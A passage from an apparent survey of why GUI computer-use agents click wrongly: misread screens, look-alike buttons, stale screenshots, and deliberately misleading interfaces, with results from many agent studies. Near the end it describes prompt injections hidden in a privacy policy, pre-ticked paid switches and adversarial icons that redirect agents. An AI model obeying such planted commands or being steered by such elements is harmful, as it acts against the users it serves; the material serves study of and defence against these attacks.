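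These numbers can't show whether an agent misread the switch or read it correctly and clicked out of habit. The three proprietary models in the test, GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, performed the exact right action less than 40% of the time, but this was largely because they clicked in the wrong place. When a click was needed, they almost always chose to click, but only about a fifth of those clicks hit the target.

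### Making the agent describe the screen first

One possible remedy is to have the agent write down what it sees before it chooses an action. Wu and colleagues prompted agents to state the switch's current position, then the position the user wanted, and to click only if they differed. The prompt raised the share of already-correct switches that UI-TARS-7B left alone from 40.0% to 71.4%, but barely changed the share for AgentCPM-GUI-8B (68.1% to 68.9%).

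Training on the same three steps worked much better. All four agents then left at least 96% of the already-correct switches alone and still clicked about 95% of the time when a click was needed.

Those scores are slightly higher than they should be. Two AI models had labelled the switches, and when the researchers checked 200 labels by hand, 91% of the positions were right, so an agent that read every switch perfectly would agree with the labels only about 91% of the time. The trained agents agreed about 96% of the time, so they had probably learned some of the labellers' mistakes. A trial on 20 live phone tasks avoided this problem, and the gains varied. OS-Atlas went from 2 successes to 11, and UI-TARS from 7 to 8.

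*HalluClear* applies the idea to whole tasks. Its agents write an observation of the screen, relate it to the goal and the history, decide on an action, and check that the action matches the decision. Training used only 9,000 examples. On 3,000 of them, the agents learned to imitate reasoning written by a larger model. On the other 6,000, they learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for following the format, choosing the right type of action and getting its details right. The reward does not depend on whether the written observation is true, so an agent that describes the screen wrongly but still clicks the right spot can get the full reward.

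The method raised the ScreenSpot-Pro score of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a later version of the agent in the switch test, from 43.8% to 48.8%. With only part of the method, the agent did slightly worse than before. It scored 41.6% when it imitated the structured reasoning without reinforcement learning, and 40.5% when it went through both stages of training without the structure. The final score is still far below GPT-6 Astra's, and because ScreenSpot-Pro tests grounding, the gain is weak evidence that the agent misreads screens less often.

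The hallucination rate is more relevant. On a set of error-prone cases, an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, found hallucinations in 41.3% of UI-TARS's responses before training and 21.7% after. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, the rate fell from 57.5% to 25.0%. Most of that drop came from the imitation stage, which brought the rate down to 29.3%. The image encoder was frozen during that stage, so the model must have learned to use the existing encoding better, although the rate includes errors of reasoning as well as perception.

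The reliability of such rates depends on the judge. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the experts about 90% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination. The three judges gave similar results for UI-TARS, but for GUI-Owl-7B one measured an improvement of 33 percentage points and another measured 16.

### Showing the agent past screenshots

Another approach is to give the agent examples. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* tested whether screenshots from earlier, similar tasks help an agent read the current one. The study sorts failures into four types:

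- Cognitive failure: the agent misunderstands the goal, the next step or whether an earlier action worked.
- Visual state misunderstanding: the agent misreads the visible screen.
- Hidden operation blindness: the agent fails to find a command that only appears after another action, such as opening a menu.
- Grounding error: the agent chooses the right target but misses it.

The agent was GPT-5.4-mini, and an AI judge labeled each failure, often with several error types. When the agent ran on OSWorld without any memory, the judge found misreading in 73.1% of tasks. On AgentNetBench, which scores single actions on recorded screens, it found misreading in 45.1% of actions, more than any other type. These two rates are not comparable, because a long task gives the agent many chances to misread a screen. An agent that misread one screen in 38 would do so at least once in about 73% of 50-step runs.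 On WebForge's web tasks, grounding errors were the most common type, at 70.0%, which the researchers attribute to small, densely packed click targets. Hidden operations were a factor in 67.1% of OSWorld tasks but only 8.0% of WebForge tasks, since web pages tend to show their controls openly.

The researchers then added memory to the OSWorld agent in different forms.

| Memory | Tasks completed | Cognitive failure | Misreading | Hidden operation | Grounding error |
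|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 82.6 | 73.1 | 67.1 | 27.5 |
| Full past screenshots | 20.4 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 78.8 | 36.1 |
| Cropped past screenshots | 25.8 | 72.4 | 68.3 | 60.3 | 32.1 |
| AGMem | 27.2 | 67.1 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 22.5 |

*Percentages for GPT-5.4-mini on 316 OSWorld tasks.*

With full screenshots, misreading fell by 3.5 points and grounding errors rose by 8.6. The researchers attribute this to old screenshots, which help the agent recognise where it is but fill its input with irrelevant elements that distract it from the right spot. Misreading fell partly because the agent completed slightly more tasks, since the judge's instructions define each rate as a share of all tasks but only failed or partly finished tasks get labels. As a share of the failures, misreading fell only from roughly 89% to 87%. Part of the rise in grounding errors may also reflect progress, because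 an agent can make a grounding error only after it has picked the right target.

The study's remedy, Action-Grounded Visual Memory or AGMem, stores only the part of the screen that an action affected. Software compares the screenshots before and after the action, draws a box around what changed, and widens the box to the smallest window, panel or dialog that contains it. AGMem stores each crop with the action and a short description of the subtask. In a new task, it first selects past runs with similar subtasks, then retrieves the five steps that best match the current situation. It measures the match partly with CLIP's image encoder, so it may confuse near-identical crops for the reasons that apply to any CLIP encoding.

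Cropping alone barely reduced misreading, from 69.6% to 68.3%, while the full system reduced it to 32.3%. The researchers credit the narrower search, but the full system also includes a detector that blocks suspect actions and retrieves examples of recovery, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

Between the cropped version and full AGMem, the misreading label disappeared from about 114 tasks, but the completion rate rose by only 1.4 points, equivalent to four or five tasks. If misreading had been the main obstacle in those 114 tasks, the agent should have finished many more of them. Either other errors were enough to make most of these tasks fail, or the judge applied the label too freely.

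The agent's weakness also limits the findings. GPT-5.4-mini completed at most 27.2% of these tasks, while the best agents now complete more than 85% of those in the Verified edition of OSWorld. A model that seldom loses track of the screen has less to gain from reminders of how the screen looks. The clutter of full screenshots might hurt its performance more than the reminders help, or might have no effect.

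## When one button or icon is taken for another

A look-alike element is a button, icon or field that resembles the intended one in appearance or wording but does something else. The two "Cancel" buttons on the Hotel Miramar's page are an extreme case, because they are identical and an agent can distinguish them only by the cards around them.

An agent can misplace a click in three ways. It may pick the wrong element, such as the "Cancel" button on the upper card. It may pick the right element but click beside it. Or it may try to click an element that doesn't exist, such as a "Change dates" button that the hotel never offered.

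The result doesn't always show which of these happened. A near miss often lands on empty background and does nothing, but in a tightly packed menu it can land on the next item, and the software then responds as if the agent had chosen that item. Better aim would prevent near misses but wouldn't help an agent that has chosen the wrong button.

### From a description to a position

Many grounding models write the coordinates of a click as text, one digit at a time. If S is the screenshot, x the description and yⱼ the j-th digit, the probability of a whole position y is

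P(y | S, x) = Πⱼ P(yⱼ | S, x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

Suppose two "Cancel" buttons are both 1,130 pixels from the left of the screen, with the lower one 640 pixels from the top and the upper one 410. The first digit of the vertical position then determines which booking the agent cancels. If the model gives "6" a probability of 0.55 and "4" a probability of 0.45, and always writes the most likely digit, it clicks the correct button. A small change in the wording or the picture could reverse those probabilities. The model would then write "4" and complete "410" just as precisely, so the click would land in the middle of the wrong button.

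A model can also locate the target and still write the wrong coordinates. In *Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Zheng and colleagues gave UI-TARS-1.5-7B 1,445 simple images, each with one coloured square on a plain grey background. The square was 28 pixels wide and filled exactly one of the patches that the image encoder divides the image into. The model hit the square in 413 images (28.6%) and clicked exactly one patch too low in 837 (57.9%).

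The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a fact from a model's internal activity. Around the middle layers, a probe located the square to within 10 pixels on average, yet the model still wrote the wrong digits with high confidence. Neo and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from real interfaces that clickable elements tend to be below eye-catching ones, but they did not test this.

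The error rate won't carry over to real pages, which look nothing like a grey square. But in a menu with 28-pixel rows, the same downward shift would select the item below the intended one. *Spatially Stable GUI Grounding via Zoom Consistency Loss* reports a similar problem on crowded, high-resolution screens, where models recognise the target well enough but don't focus stably on its location.

### Can the probabilities give a wrong choice away?

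A model that is uncertain which of two buttons to click should spread its probability over different digits for the click coordinates. *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for this spread in two small grounding models, ShowUI-2B and UGround-V1-2B.

To sort the models' errors, they first scattered icons over a Windows wallpaper, asked the models to click one, and compared each click with the known position of every icon. The models hit the right icon 59.1% of the time. Near misses and clicks on a wrong icon each made up about a fifth of all clicks, and only 1.4% were not near any icon.

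Resemblance can't explain all the wrong picks, because the researchers chose icons that looked distinct. The rule for sorting errors checks the distance to the target first, so a click inside a neighbouring icon counts as a near miss rather than a wrong pick if the icons are close enough.

To measure hesitation, the researchers devised the Peak Sharpness Score. Let v₀ to v₉ be the model's scores for the ten possible digits, and m the highest of them. The formula in the preprint averages the slopes on either side of the peak, but the intermediate steps cancel out. For any peak from 1 to 8, what remains is

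PSS = m × (m − (v₀ + v₉)/2)

So a rival peak in the middle of the range affects the score only if it lowers m. If the scores are probabilities, a model split 0.55 to 0.45 between "6" and "4" gets 0.55², or about 0.30. The same split between "6" and "5" gets the same score, though those digits may be two positions on or near one large button. The score therefore measures how strongly the model favours its top digit, and doesn't distinguish uncertainty about which button to click from uncertainty about where to click on one button.

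The confidence score still carries some information. On ScreenSpot, an older grounding test, UGround's score averaged 0.52 for correct clicks, 0.43 for near misses and 0.25 for all other errors. The gap between correct clicks and near misses was not statistically significant, which fits the confident near misses on the coloured squares. Scores also varied so much within each group that, if they were roughly normally distributed, a random correct click would score higher than a random error from the last group only about three times in four. For Qwen2-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, the three averages were almost equal.

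A special score may not be necessary, because perplexity, a standard measure of a model's uncertainty about its own output, rose from 1.12 for correct clicks to 1.17 for near misses and 1.30 for wrong icons. *Entropy-Aware GUI Grounding* likewise finds that entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability, correlates strongly with grounding failures.

Tao and colleagues also tried cropping the screenshot to 80% of its width and height, centred as far as possible on the model's first answer, and asking again. ShowUI's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 79.0% and UGround's from 77.7% to 79.1%, though UGround's accuracy on mobile icons fell from 72.0% to 66.4%. Cropping should help more with clicking accurately than with choosing the right element, because if the first answer was the wrong "Cancel" button, the crop puts that button in the centre.

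### Similar icons and missing icons

*Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*, by Zhang, Jing and colleagues, introduces GUI-HalluBench, a test set of 2,000 cases, half on English screens and half on Chinese ones. In about 40% of the cases, the screen contains the requested element and something easily confused with it, such as a "Tennis" icon and a "Table Tennis" icon. In the other 60%, the model should report that the requested element is missing. An AI model proposed the cases, and at least three people reviewed each label.

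| Model | Located the right element despite a similar one | Rejected a missing element |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.2 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 50.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2 | 67.8 |
| JEDI-7B | 63.3 | 43.5 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.0 | 62.5 |

*Percentages on the English screens.*

JEDI-7B, a specialised grounding model, located the right element far more often than GPT-4o. But when the element was missing, it still gave a position in 56.5% of cases, compared with 30.6% for GPT-4o. Grounding models train mostly on requests for elements that exist, which may make them too likely to give a position. The prompt made this worse by allowing only coordinates, so a model had to break the required format to report that the element was missing.

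The middle column overstates how often models confuse similar elements, because it also counts misses where the model aimed badly or pointed somewhere else. GPT-4o's error rate of 52.8% is therefore an upper limit on how often it mistook the look-alike for the target.

Accuracy on the English look-alike cases rose by 1 to 3.5 percentage points when models were prompted to list everything on the screen before answering. Further training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on these cases from 62.2% to 69.1%, and the rate at which it rejected requests for missing elements from 67.8% to 74.3%. The training data included 10,000 screens with deliberately confusing or impossible requests, but also 20,000 screens with every element labelled and about 1.2 million public examples. The comparison doesn't show which of these helped.

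### Knowing what each look-alike does

An agent may pick the wrong icon because it doesn't know what the icons do. *AutoGUI-v2* (2026) tests this knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Each question highlights an element, or a larger region such as a toolbar, and asks what will happen if the user interacts with it. Some wrong options describe what similar-looking items on the same screen do, and others describe unrelated functions.

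GPT-5 answered 88.1% of the questions about regions correctly. It chose a look-alike's function in 9.1% of them and an unrelated function in 2.8%. *AutoGUI-v2* takes this as evidence that look-alikes trick the models, but the ratio also depends on how many options of each kind a question offers. If each question had three look-alike options and one unrelated option, picking wrong answers at random would produce nearly the same split.

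For single elements, the difference almost disappeared for GPT-5, which chose a look-alike's function in 16.9% of questions and an unrelated one in 16.6%. The gap was wider for Gemini 2.5 Pro (18.0% against 11.7%) and Qwen3-VL-8B (27.2% against 15.7%). Resemblance may well mislead those two models, but GPT-5's mistakes on single elements look more like a general failure to identify what small icons do.

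These questions involve no clicking. In a separate test with 1,076 elements, GPT-5 clicked the right one only 3.8% of the time, probably in large part because of a mismatch in scale. In *GUI-PRIMITIVES*, Jahin and Parvez (2026) found in their own tests that OpenAI's service shrinks large screenshots and that GPT-5 then gives coordinates for the smaller copy. Unless the tester converts those coordinates back to the original scale, a correct choice counts as a miss.

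### Finding an element by its position

When two elements look the same, a description has to distinguish them by position, as in "the Cancel button on the lower card." GUI-Primitives tests whether models follow such descriptions. The two instructions in each of its 497 pairs share a screenshot and a reference element. One might ask for the icon to the left of "Save" and the other for the icon to its right. A model that ignores the relation and always clicks the same icon can get only one of the two right.

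Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 19 models, with 31.3%. But the models seldom clicked the other candidate. Depending on the relation, 60% to 92% of clicks landed on neither candidate.

| Relation | Clicks on neither candidate | Right choice when a click hit one |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 83.2 | 90.3 |
| Above or below | 79.2 | 90.4 |
| Nearest or farthest | 92.4 | 89.1 |
| First or second in a list | 60.3 | 82.0 |
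| Inside or outside a panel | 91.9 | 54.8 |
| Visible or partly covered | 88.1 | 55.4 |

*Percentages, pooled over 19 models. The table omits alignment, where the result depended on the scoring rule.*

In the last two rows, which come entirely from artificial screens, the choice was statistically no better than chance. For the other relations, models that hit one of the candidates usually chose the one described. On 185 items checked by people, Opus 4.7 hit a candidate 62 times, and 60 of those choices were correct. That is about as accurate as the human annotators, who only had to choose between two boxes, but the items on which Opus hit a candidate may have been the easy ones.

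A click that lands on neither candidate may still land on another element. In 28% of Opus 4.7's failures, the click was on or near the reference element, as if an agent asked for the icon to the right of "Save" had clicked "Save" itself. The agent also takes one element for another here, but because of the description rather than the icon's appearance.

When Jahin and Parvez marked the two candidates with numbers, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 30% to 87%, so that model's main difficulty was reaching the candidates. Opus 4.7's accuracy rose only from 31% to 40%, a gain that was not statistically significant.

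The low scores are hard to reconcile with the performance of Opus 4.8, a later version, which completes more than 80% of OSWorld-Verified tasks. In the test, models had to give a coordinate immediately, without zooming in or retrying, and only exact hits counted. On the artificial screens, Claude Haiku 4.5 hit the target 36.3% of the time but came within two target diagonals of its centre 76.3% of the time. On real screenshots, where the targets were much smaller, it never hit the target and came that close only 23.0% of the time.

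### Evidence that look-alikes do little harm

Zhao, Chen and Wang (2026) provide the main contrary evidence in *WinDeskGround*. They composed desktops by pasting real window screenshots onto a Windows wallpaper, which let them vary one condition at a time. As they increased the number of windows to 12, three open models, UGround-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and InfiGUI-G1-7B, kept hitting the target about 70% to 80% of the time. Accuracy also stayed nearly flat when they added windows containing elements with a similar meaning, such as a second "Login" button.

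Partly covering the target had a far larger effect. The same models scored above 75% when the target was fully visible and below 20% when only 30–50% of it showed. In one case, a window partly covered the "Paste" option in a menu, and UGround clicked a similar, fully visible icon elsewhere, even though the option's text and icon were still recognisable. Models can apparently click a look-alike when the target is partly covered, even if the same look-alike causes no errors when the target is fully visible.

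Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the look-alike test may underestimate the problem. The decoy windows sat behind the target's window, so a model could do well just by choosing whatever was in front. The Miramar's two buttons are in the same window, so that strategy would not help there.

The models sometimes failed even when the target was in the foreground. Told to click the "Like" button in a video player, UGround clicked an identical thumbs-up in the background. The short instruction fitted both icons, and only the context made the player's button the obvious choice. Three people checked 100 of the samples and judged that only 85% of the instructions described exactly one element, so some apparent confusion between similar elements comes from ambiguous instructions.

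### Why the results differ

Occlusion explains the collapse within WinDeskGround, but not why models also do badly on tests that mostly show the whole target. Wording is a better candidate. *AutoGUI-v2* compares different descriptions of the same elements, including one of what the element does and one of how it looks. Four of the models it tests also appear in WinDeskGround.

| Model | AutoGUI-v2, by function | AutoGUI-v2, by appearance | WinDeskGround, target visible |
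|---|---|---|---|
| InfiGUI-G1-7B | 56.6 | 69.4 | 70–80 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 54.1 | 68.9 | 70–80 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 20.8 | 28.7 | about 50 |
| UGround-7B | 14.2 | 18.9 | 70–80 |

*Percentage of clicks that hit the target.*

Describing the element's appearance raised accuracy by 12.8 points for InfiGUI and 14.8 points for UI-TARS, bringing both close to their WinDeskGround level. The WinDeskGround descriptions covered both function and appearance, so wording could explain most of the gap for these two models. For UGround, it explains less than five points of a gap of more than 55.

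Target size probably contributes to the rest. Nearly a quarter of the AutoGUI-v2 clicking tasks use screenshots of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, where a button may take up a tiny part of the image. In GUI-Primitives, the 19 models together hit 2.2% of the smallest quarter of targets and 9.2% of the largest. The large targets came mostly from artificial screens, which may have been easier in other ways, so the difference may not be due to size alone.

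Crowding probably doesn't explain these errors. On AutoGUI-v2, InfiGUI hit 63.7% of the targets with the most neighbours and 51.5% of those with the fewest, perhaps because the surrounding buttons help to show what an icon is for. In WinDeskGround, extra windows also had little effect on the results.

None of these tests isolates the effect of resemblance within a single window. A test that did would keep the target and its description fixed while adding or removing a look-alike beside it. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, came closer by adding harmless-looking icons to screenshots on which two leading agents had originally clicked correctly. Once a model had been misled for the first time, the added icon drew the click in more than 15% of later trials, compared with less than 1% for icons added at random.

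The contrast suggests that particular icons can make the model miss a target it would otherwise hit, while extra clutter rarely does. But the 15% applies only to screens where the model had already made a mistake once, so it doesn't show how often the model would make the same mistake on an ordinary page.

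## When the screen changes between looking and clicking

An agent can read both dates correctly, choose the right "Cancel" button, click its exact centre, and still cancel the wrong booking if it is working from a stale screen, a screenshot that no longer matches the interface when the click lands.

Suppose the Miramar's website lists the most recently updated booking first. An agent trying to cancel the 21 May stay takes a screenshot, which shows that booking below the 12 May one. It decides to click the lower card's button, 640 pixels from the top. Four seconds after the screenshot, a hotel clerk adds a note to the 21 May booking, and the two cards swap places. The agent clicks the planned spot 6.5 seconds after the screenshot, but the button there now cancels the 12 May stay. The dialog that follows shows no date, so it does not reveal the mistake.

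### The gap between check and use

In computer security, this kind of error has long been called "time of check to time of use." *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its origin in operating systems. A program uses a file's name to check that it can safely open the file, then uses the name again to open it. If someone makes the name point to another file in between, the program opens a file it never checked. Programmers avoid this by having the program get a fixed reference to the file and do everything through that reference, or by using a single operation that both checks and opens the file.

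For a GUI agent, the screenshot is the check and the click is the use. A position on the screen plays the part of the file name, because different buttons can occupy it at different times. Jiang and colleagues write s_c for the state of the page at the check and s_u for its state at the use. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The action goes wrong if

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

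The second condition excludes the many changes that don't affect the target. In the Miramar example, "click at 640 pixels" refers to the 21 May stay before the swap and the 12 May stay after it.

The gap between screenshot and action is long because the model must process the screenshot and write out its reasoning before it acts. Browsers have no command that freezes a page in the meantime. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks and found that the gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Jiang and colleagues put a typical reasoning step in a browser at 5 to 15 seconds.

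If a page changed at random moments, once every ten minutes on average, a change would fall into about 1.1% of 6.5-second gaps between looking and clicking. But many real changes come just after a page opens, which is also when the agent takes its screenshot. In the desktop runs reported in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026), the screen took a median of 1.22 seconds to settle after an action, but one time in a hundred it took 15.8 seconds or more. Harnesses usually wait for a fixed time rather than until the screen settles, and in OSWorld's official scripts that time ranges from 0 to 10 seconds. A short wait produces screenshots of half-loaded pages, and a long one wastes time on almost every step.

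### What can change

**An element moves or something covers it.** On the Forbes homepage, Jiang and colleagues found an advertisement that loads shortly after the article links and covers part of the area where an agent would click. A click there then opens the advertiser's page. Some harnesses avoid this by clicking on an element in the page's code instead of a position on the screen. The click then reaches the element even if it has moved, and usually fails if it has been removed.

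**The content changes in place.** An agent has instructions to buy a plane ticket if it costs $600 or less. The page shows $500, the agent decides to buy, and the price rises to $700 before the agent clicks. The "Buy" button hasn't moved, so clicking by element doesn't help. The Miramar's list could belong under either heading, depending on how the developer built it. If the site moves the cards, a reference to the lower card's button still points to the 21 May booking, which is now at the top. If the site rewrites the cards' text in place, clicking the same button cancels the 12 May stay.

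An action can become invalid before the agent completes it. For example, an agent may type the correct login code into the correct box after the code has expired. It can request a new code, but if it always takes longer than the code lasts, every attempt will fail.

Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, tested whether such failures come from slowness or from misunderstanding. The model had to press one of three keys in response to a prompt that appeared for 650 milliseconds. It succeeded in 21 of 42 trials when it had to work out its answer after the prompt appeared, and in 33 when it had prepared a response to each possible prompt beforehand and only had to pick one. It never pressed a wrong key in either condition, which suggests that the failures came from slowness. Preparing responses requires knowing the possible prompts in advance, though, and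 few ordinary tasks allow that.

### How often it happens by accident

Su and colleagues recorded the screen ten times a second while agents worked on 100 OSWorld-Verified tasks. With MiMo-V2.6-Flash as the agent, something on the screen changed noticeably between the screenshot and the action in 17.4% of steps. But the area around the target changed in only 1.2% of actions that had a target. The figures were nearly the same with a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B.

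If each of 30 clicks independently carried a 1.2% risk of landing on a changed target, about 30% of tasks would include at least one such click. Most of these changes must be harmless, however. Su and colleagues' own system, NightWatch, cut the share of steps with any change from 17.4% to 8.3% and the share with changed targets from 1.2% to 0.8%, but the success rate only went from 66.3% to 68.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs. On this test, stale screens explain few of the failures. Little changes in the original test unless the agent does something, though OSWORLD 2.0 adds some tasks with moving interfaces.

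*Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces DynaCU-Bench, a set of 100 browser tasks with content that changes, such as live dashboards, rotating product displays and messages that vanish. Su and colleagues ran the 49 tasks that need no sound with a version of NightWatch that could not cancel outdated actions. The target had changed before 15.9% of its actions.

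Some stale screens come from faults in the harness. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source agent programs. In 13 of the programs, the harness acted without checking that the target was ready, for instance by typing a query before the browser window was active. In eight, it reported success or took the next screenshot too early. One of these, Cua, reported that a key press had worked before the operating system had redrawn the window, so the next screenshot still showed the old state. These faults are common across programs, but the counts don't measure how often a user would run into one.

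Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, built small tasks with controlled timing to test the effect of a single harmless change. In one, a notice appeared at the top of a form two seconds after the page opened and pushed the "Continue" button down. Qwen3.8-27B clicked where the button had been and missed in all 100 trials. In another, the agent had to click a balloon drifting at 8 pixels per second. It hit the balloon every time when the program paused while the model ran, but never when the balloon kept moving, even though its clicks arrived before the deadline.

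### Ten browser agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases, nine on pages they had built and five on live sites such as eBay and Yahoo Finance. Seven of the agents failed all 14. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed the five cases in which elements moved or something covered them, but failed the nine in which content changed or an action expired.

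This split comes from how the agents clicked. The three that partly succeeded acted on elements, while those that clicked on screen positions failed. Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks on positions, and it failed every case, which shows that how an agent clicks matters more than how it observes the page.

The failure rates are so high partly because the researchers timed the changes on their own pages to happen while the agent was thinking. The rates show how often agents fail when the screen changes before they act, but not how often such changes occur. In two of the live cases, the agent also had to give the current price of Apple shares or Bitcoin, and its answer counted as wrong if the price had changed by the time it replied. Both prices update every few seconds, so a slow agent could hardly pass.

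The researchers then added a check to one of the agents, OpenAI's sample computer-use app. While the model reasons, the browser keeps a log of changes to the page's structure and text, to attributes such as whether a button is disabled, and to the size of visible elements. Just before the click, the harness checks the log, and if it contains any changes, the harness cancels the click and alerts the user.

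The agent failed all 14 cases without the check and none with it. A case counted as failed if any of its ten runs went wrong. A warning in the prompt to watch for page updates made no difference, because the agent still had no new screenshot to look at. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

The check left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between reading the log and clicking. The researchers tried to make a change fall within that gap and succeeded in 5 of 2,000 trials. A larger weakness is that the check stops for nearly every logged change. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements can cause needless pauses, but they don't report how many. Their test also counts a cancelled click as a success even though the task remains unfinished. The log doesn't record a login code expiring on the server if the page doesn't change.

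### The desktop check

A browser's log doesn't cover other programs, so Xu's check for desktop agents compares pictures. Just before each click, the harness takes a new screenshot and cancels the click if it finds any of the following:

- The 160-by-160-pixel area around the click has a structural similarity below 0.92 to the same area in the old screenshot, where 1 means identical.
- More than 0.2% of the pixels elsewhere have clearly changed.
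- A new window has appeared with a word such as "alert" or "warning" in its title.

Without the check, deliberate changes to the screen redirected from none to all of Claude Opus 4.6's clicks, depending on the kind of change. With the check, the harness stopped every click in 180 trials with visible changes. In 45 trials where the change didn't alter the pixels, it stopped one click, and only because of an unrelated animation. Xu reports that the check adds less than 0.1 seconds per click and raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials. Thirty trials are too few to rule out false alarms, since a check that wrongly stopped one click in ten would still raise none in 30 trials about 4% of the time.

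With these thresholds, the check would probably miss the swapped cards at the Miramar. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 0.2% is about 64 by 64 pixels. The two cards differ only in their dates, so the swap changes four digits, or a few hundred pixels. If the dates are more than 80 pixels from the button, the area around the click looks the same. But a small advertisement refreshing in a corner would cancel the click. The browser log would record the swap, because the site has to change either the order of the cards or their text. A check made after the click might also detect it, but by then the booking may be gone.

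Su and colleagues retested Xu's check and got less favourable results. It took 1.4 seconds per checked click, mostly because the harness had to fetch a screenshot and a list of windows each time. On OSWorld, it cancelled 3.5 clicks per 100 steps. Targets changed about a third as often in runs without the check, so most of the cancelled clicks would probably have hit an unchanged target. The success rate rose only slightly, from 66.3% to 67.3%.

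On DynaCU-Bench, the success rate was lower with the check (33.3% of tasks) than without it (39.5%). Most of the loss came from live dashboards, where success fell from 70.4% to 51.9%, and from short-lived messages, where it fell from 36.7% to 20.0%. The check can't distinguish a routine refresh from a change that matters, and each cancelled click requires another round of reasoning. The samples are small and the researchers have a competing system, but the explanation fits the way the check works.

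Their own system replaces the pixel thresholds with a small model of 0.8 billion parameters, which answers fixed questions such as whether the target is still present and whether a pop-up covers it. The system can cancel a click or interrupt the agent's reasoning. On DynaCU-Bench, 3.6% of actions had a target that had changed, compared with 15.9% when the system couldn't cancel clicks. With the system, the larger agent's success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, while the smaller agent's stayed at 34.7%. The system needs a graphics processor and doesn't speed up the agent's reasoning. In 21 of the 49 tasks, the agent failed every run with or without the system, often because the screen changed again before the agent had finished responding.

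### After a click is cancelled

When a check finds that the screen has changed, the agent can take a new screenshot and let the model decide again. Chen and Wang compared this with keeping the original action and with updating only its details, such as where to click or the code to type.

| Change while Qwen3.8-27B was deciding | Keep the action | Decide again | Update the details |
|---|---|---|---|
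| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Notice pushes the button down | 0 | not reported | 100 |

*Successful trials out of 100.*

Deciding again works when the screen changes once and then stays still, as it does after the Miramar's cards swap, but if the screen keeps changing, the second decision goes out of date too. When the balloon drifted at 2 pixels per second, the original click would still have hit it, but deciding again added several seconds, and by then the balloon was out of reach.

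Updating took about a thousandth of a second, but Chen and Wang had to write the update rule for each task. The rule also assumes that the planned action is still correct. In a trading task where a "buy" signal turned into "sell", the agent had to reconsider the action itself, and updating the click position would not have helped.

Jiang and colleagues suggest closing the remaining gap with a conditional click command in the browser. The agent would ask the browser to click the button only if its card still showed "21 May", and the browser would check and click in one step, much as operating systems check and act on files in one step. Browsers don't offer such a command yet. It would also check only what the page shows, so the hotel's server would have to check the condition too, to catch a price change that hadn't yet reached the page.

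## When interface elements are designed to mislead

Most of the failures described so far can happen without anyone intending them. For example, the two "Cancel" buttons at the Hotel Miramar look alike only because the site builds every card from one template. But the large green "Continue" button, which swaps a refund for a voucher, saves the hotel money. It is a misleading element, meaning one designed to prompt an action the user did not intend. When a site's owner uses such an element for gain, it is called a dark pattern. Outsiders can also place misleading elements, such as an advertiser's fake download button or the look-alike icons that researchers added to screenshots to get an agent to click them.

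*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) counts something as a dark pattern only if it deceives or manipulates, is intended to do so, and is part of the interface. The second condition excludes clumsy design, and the third excludes phishing emails and malware. The paper distinguishes six types, shown here with examples from an imaginary hotel site.

| Type | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
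| Sneaking | Adds a cost or commitment without asking | Travel insurance is already ticked |
| Urgency | Invents time pressure | A countdown restarts whenever the page reloads |
| Misdirection | Steers through wording or visual emphasis | A big green button outshines the small grey link |
| Social proof | Appeals to what other people do | "37 people are looking at this room" |
| Obstruction | Makes the unwanted choice laborious | Booking takes one page and cancelling takes six |
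| Forced action | Presents an optional step as required | The page asks for an account and hides the guest option |

A dark pattern also differs from a prompt injection, which is text on a page written to look like a command from the user. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested both on 234 altered web pages. In one version, they buried commands in a privacy policy. In another, they added a switch, already on, that signed the user up for a paid membership. The buried commands worked 66% to 74% of the time on agents using GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek, and the switch worked nearly every time on five of the six agents. Ignoring every command on a web page would protect a model from the privacy policy but not from the switch, because the switch contains no command.

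Dark patterns are also far more common. A 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer agencies abroad found at least one possible dark pattern in nearly 76% of the websites and apps it examined (cited in Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*).

### How often agents fall for them

DECEPTICON contains 700 tasks, 600 on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. A typical task is to buy a bouquet for under $30 on a site where premium delivery is already ticked. An agent can always avoid the trick and still finish the task. On versions of the generated sites without the trick, every agent finished at least 98.7% of the tasks.

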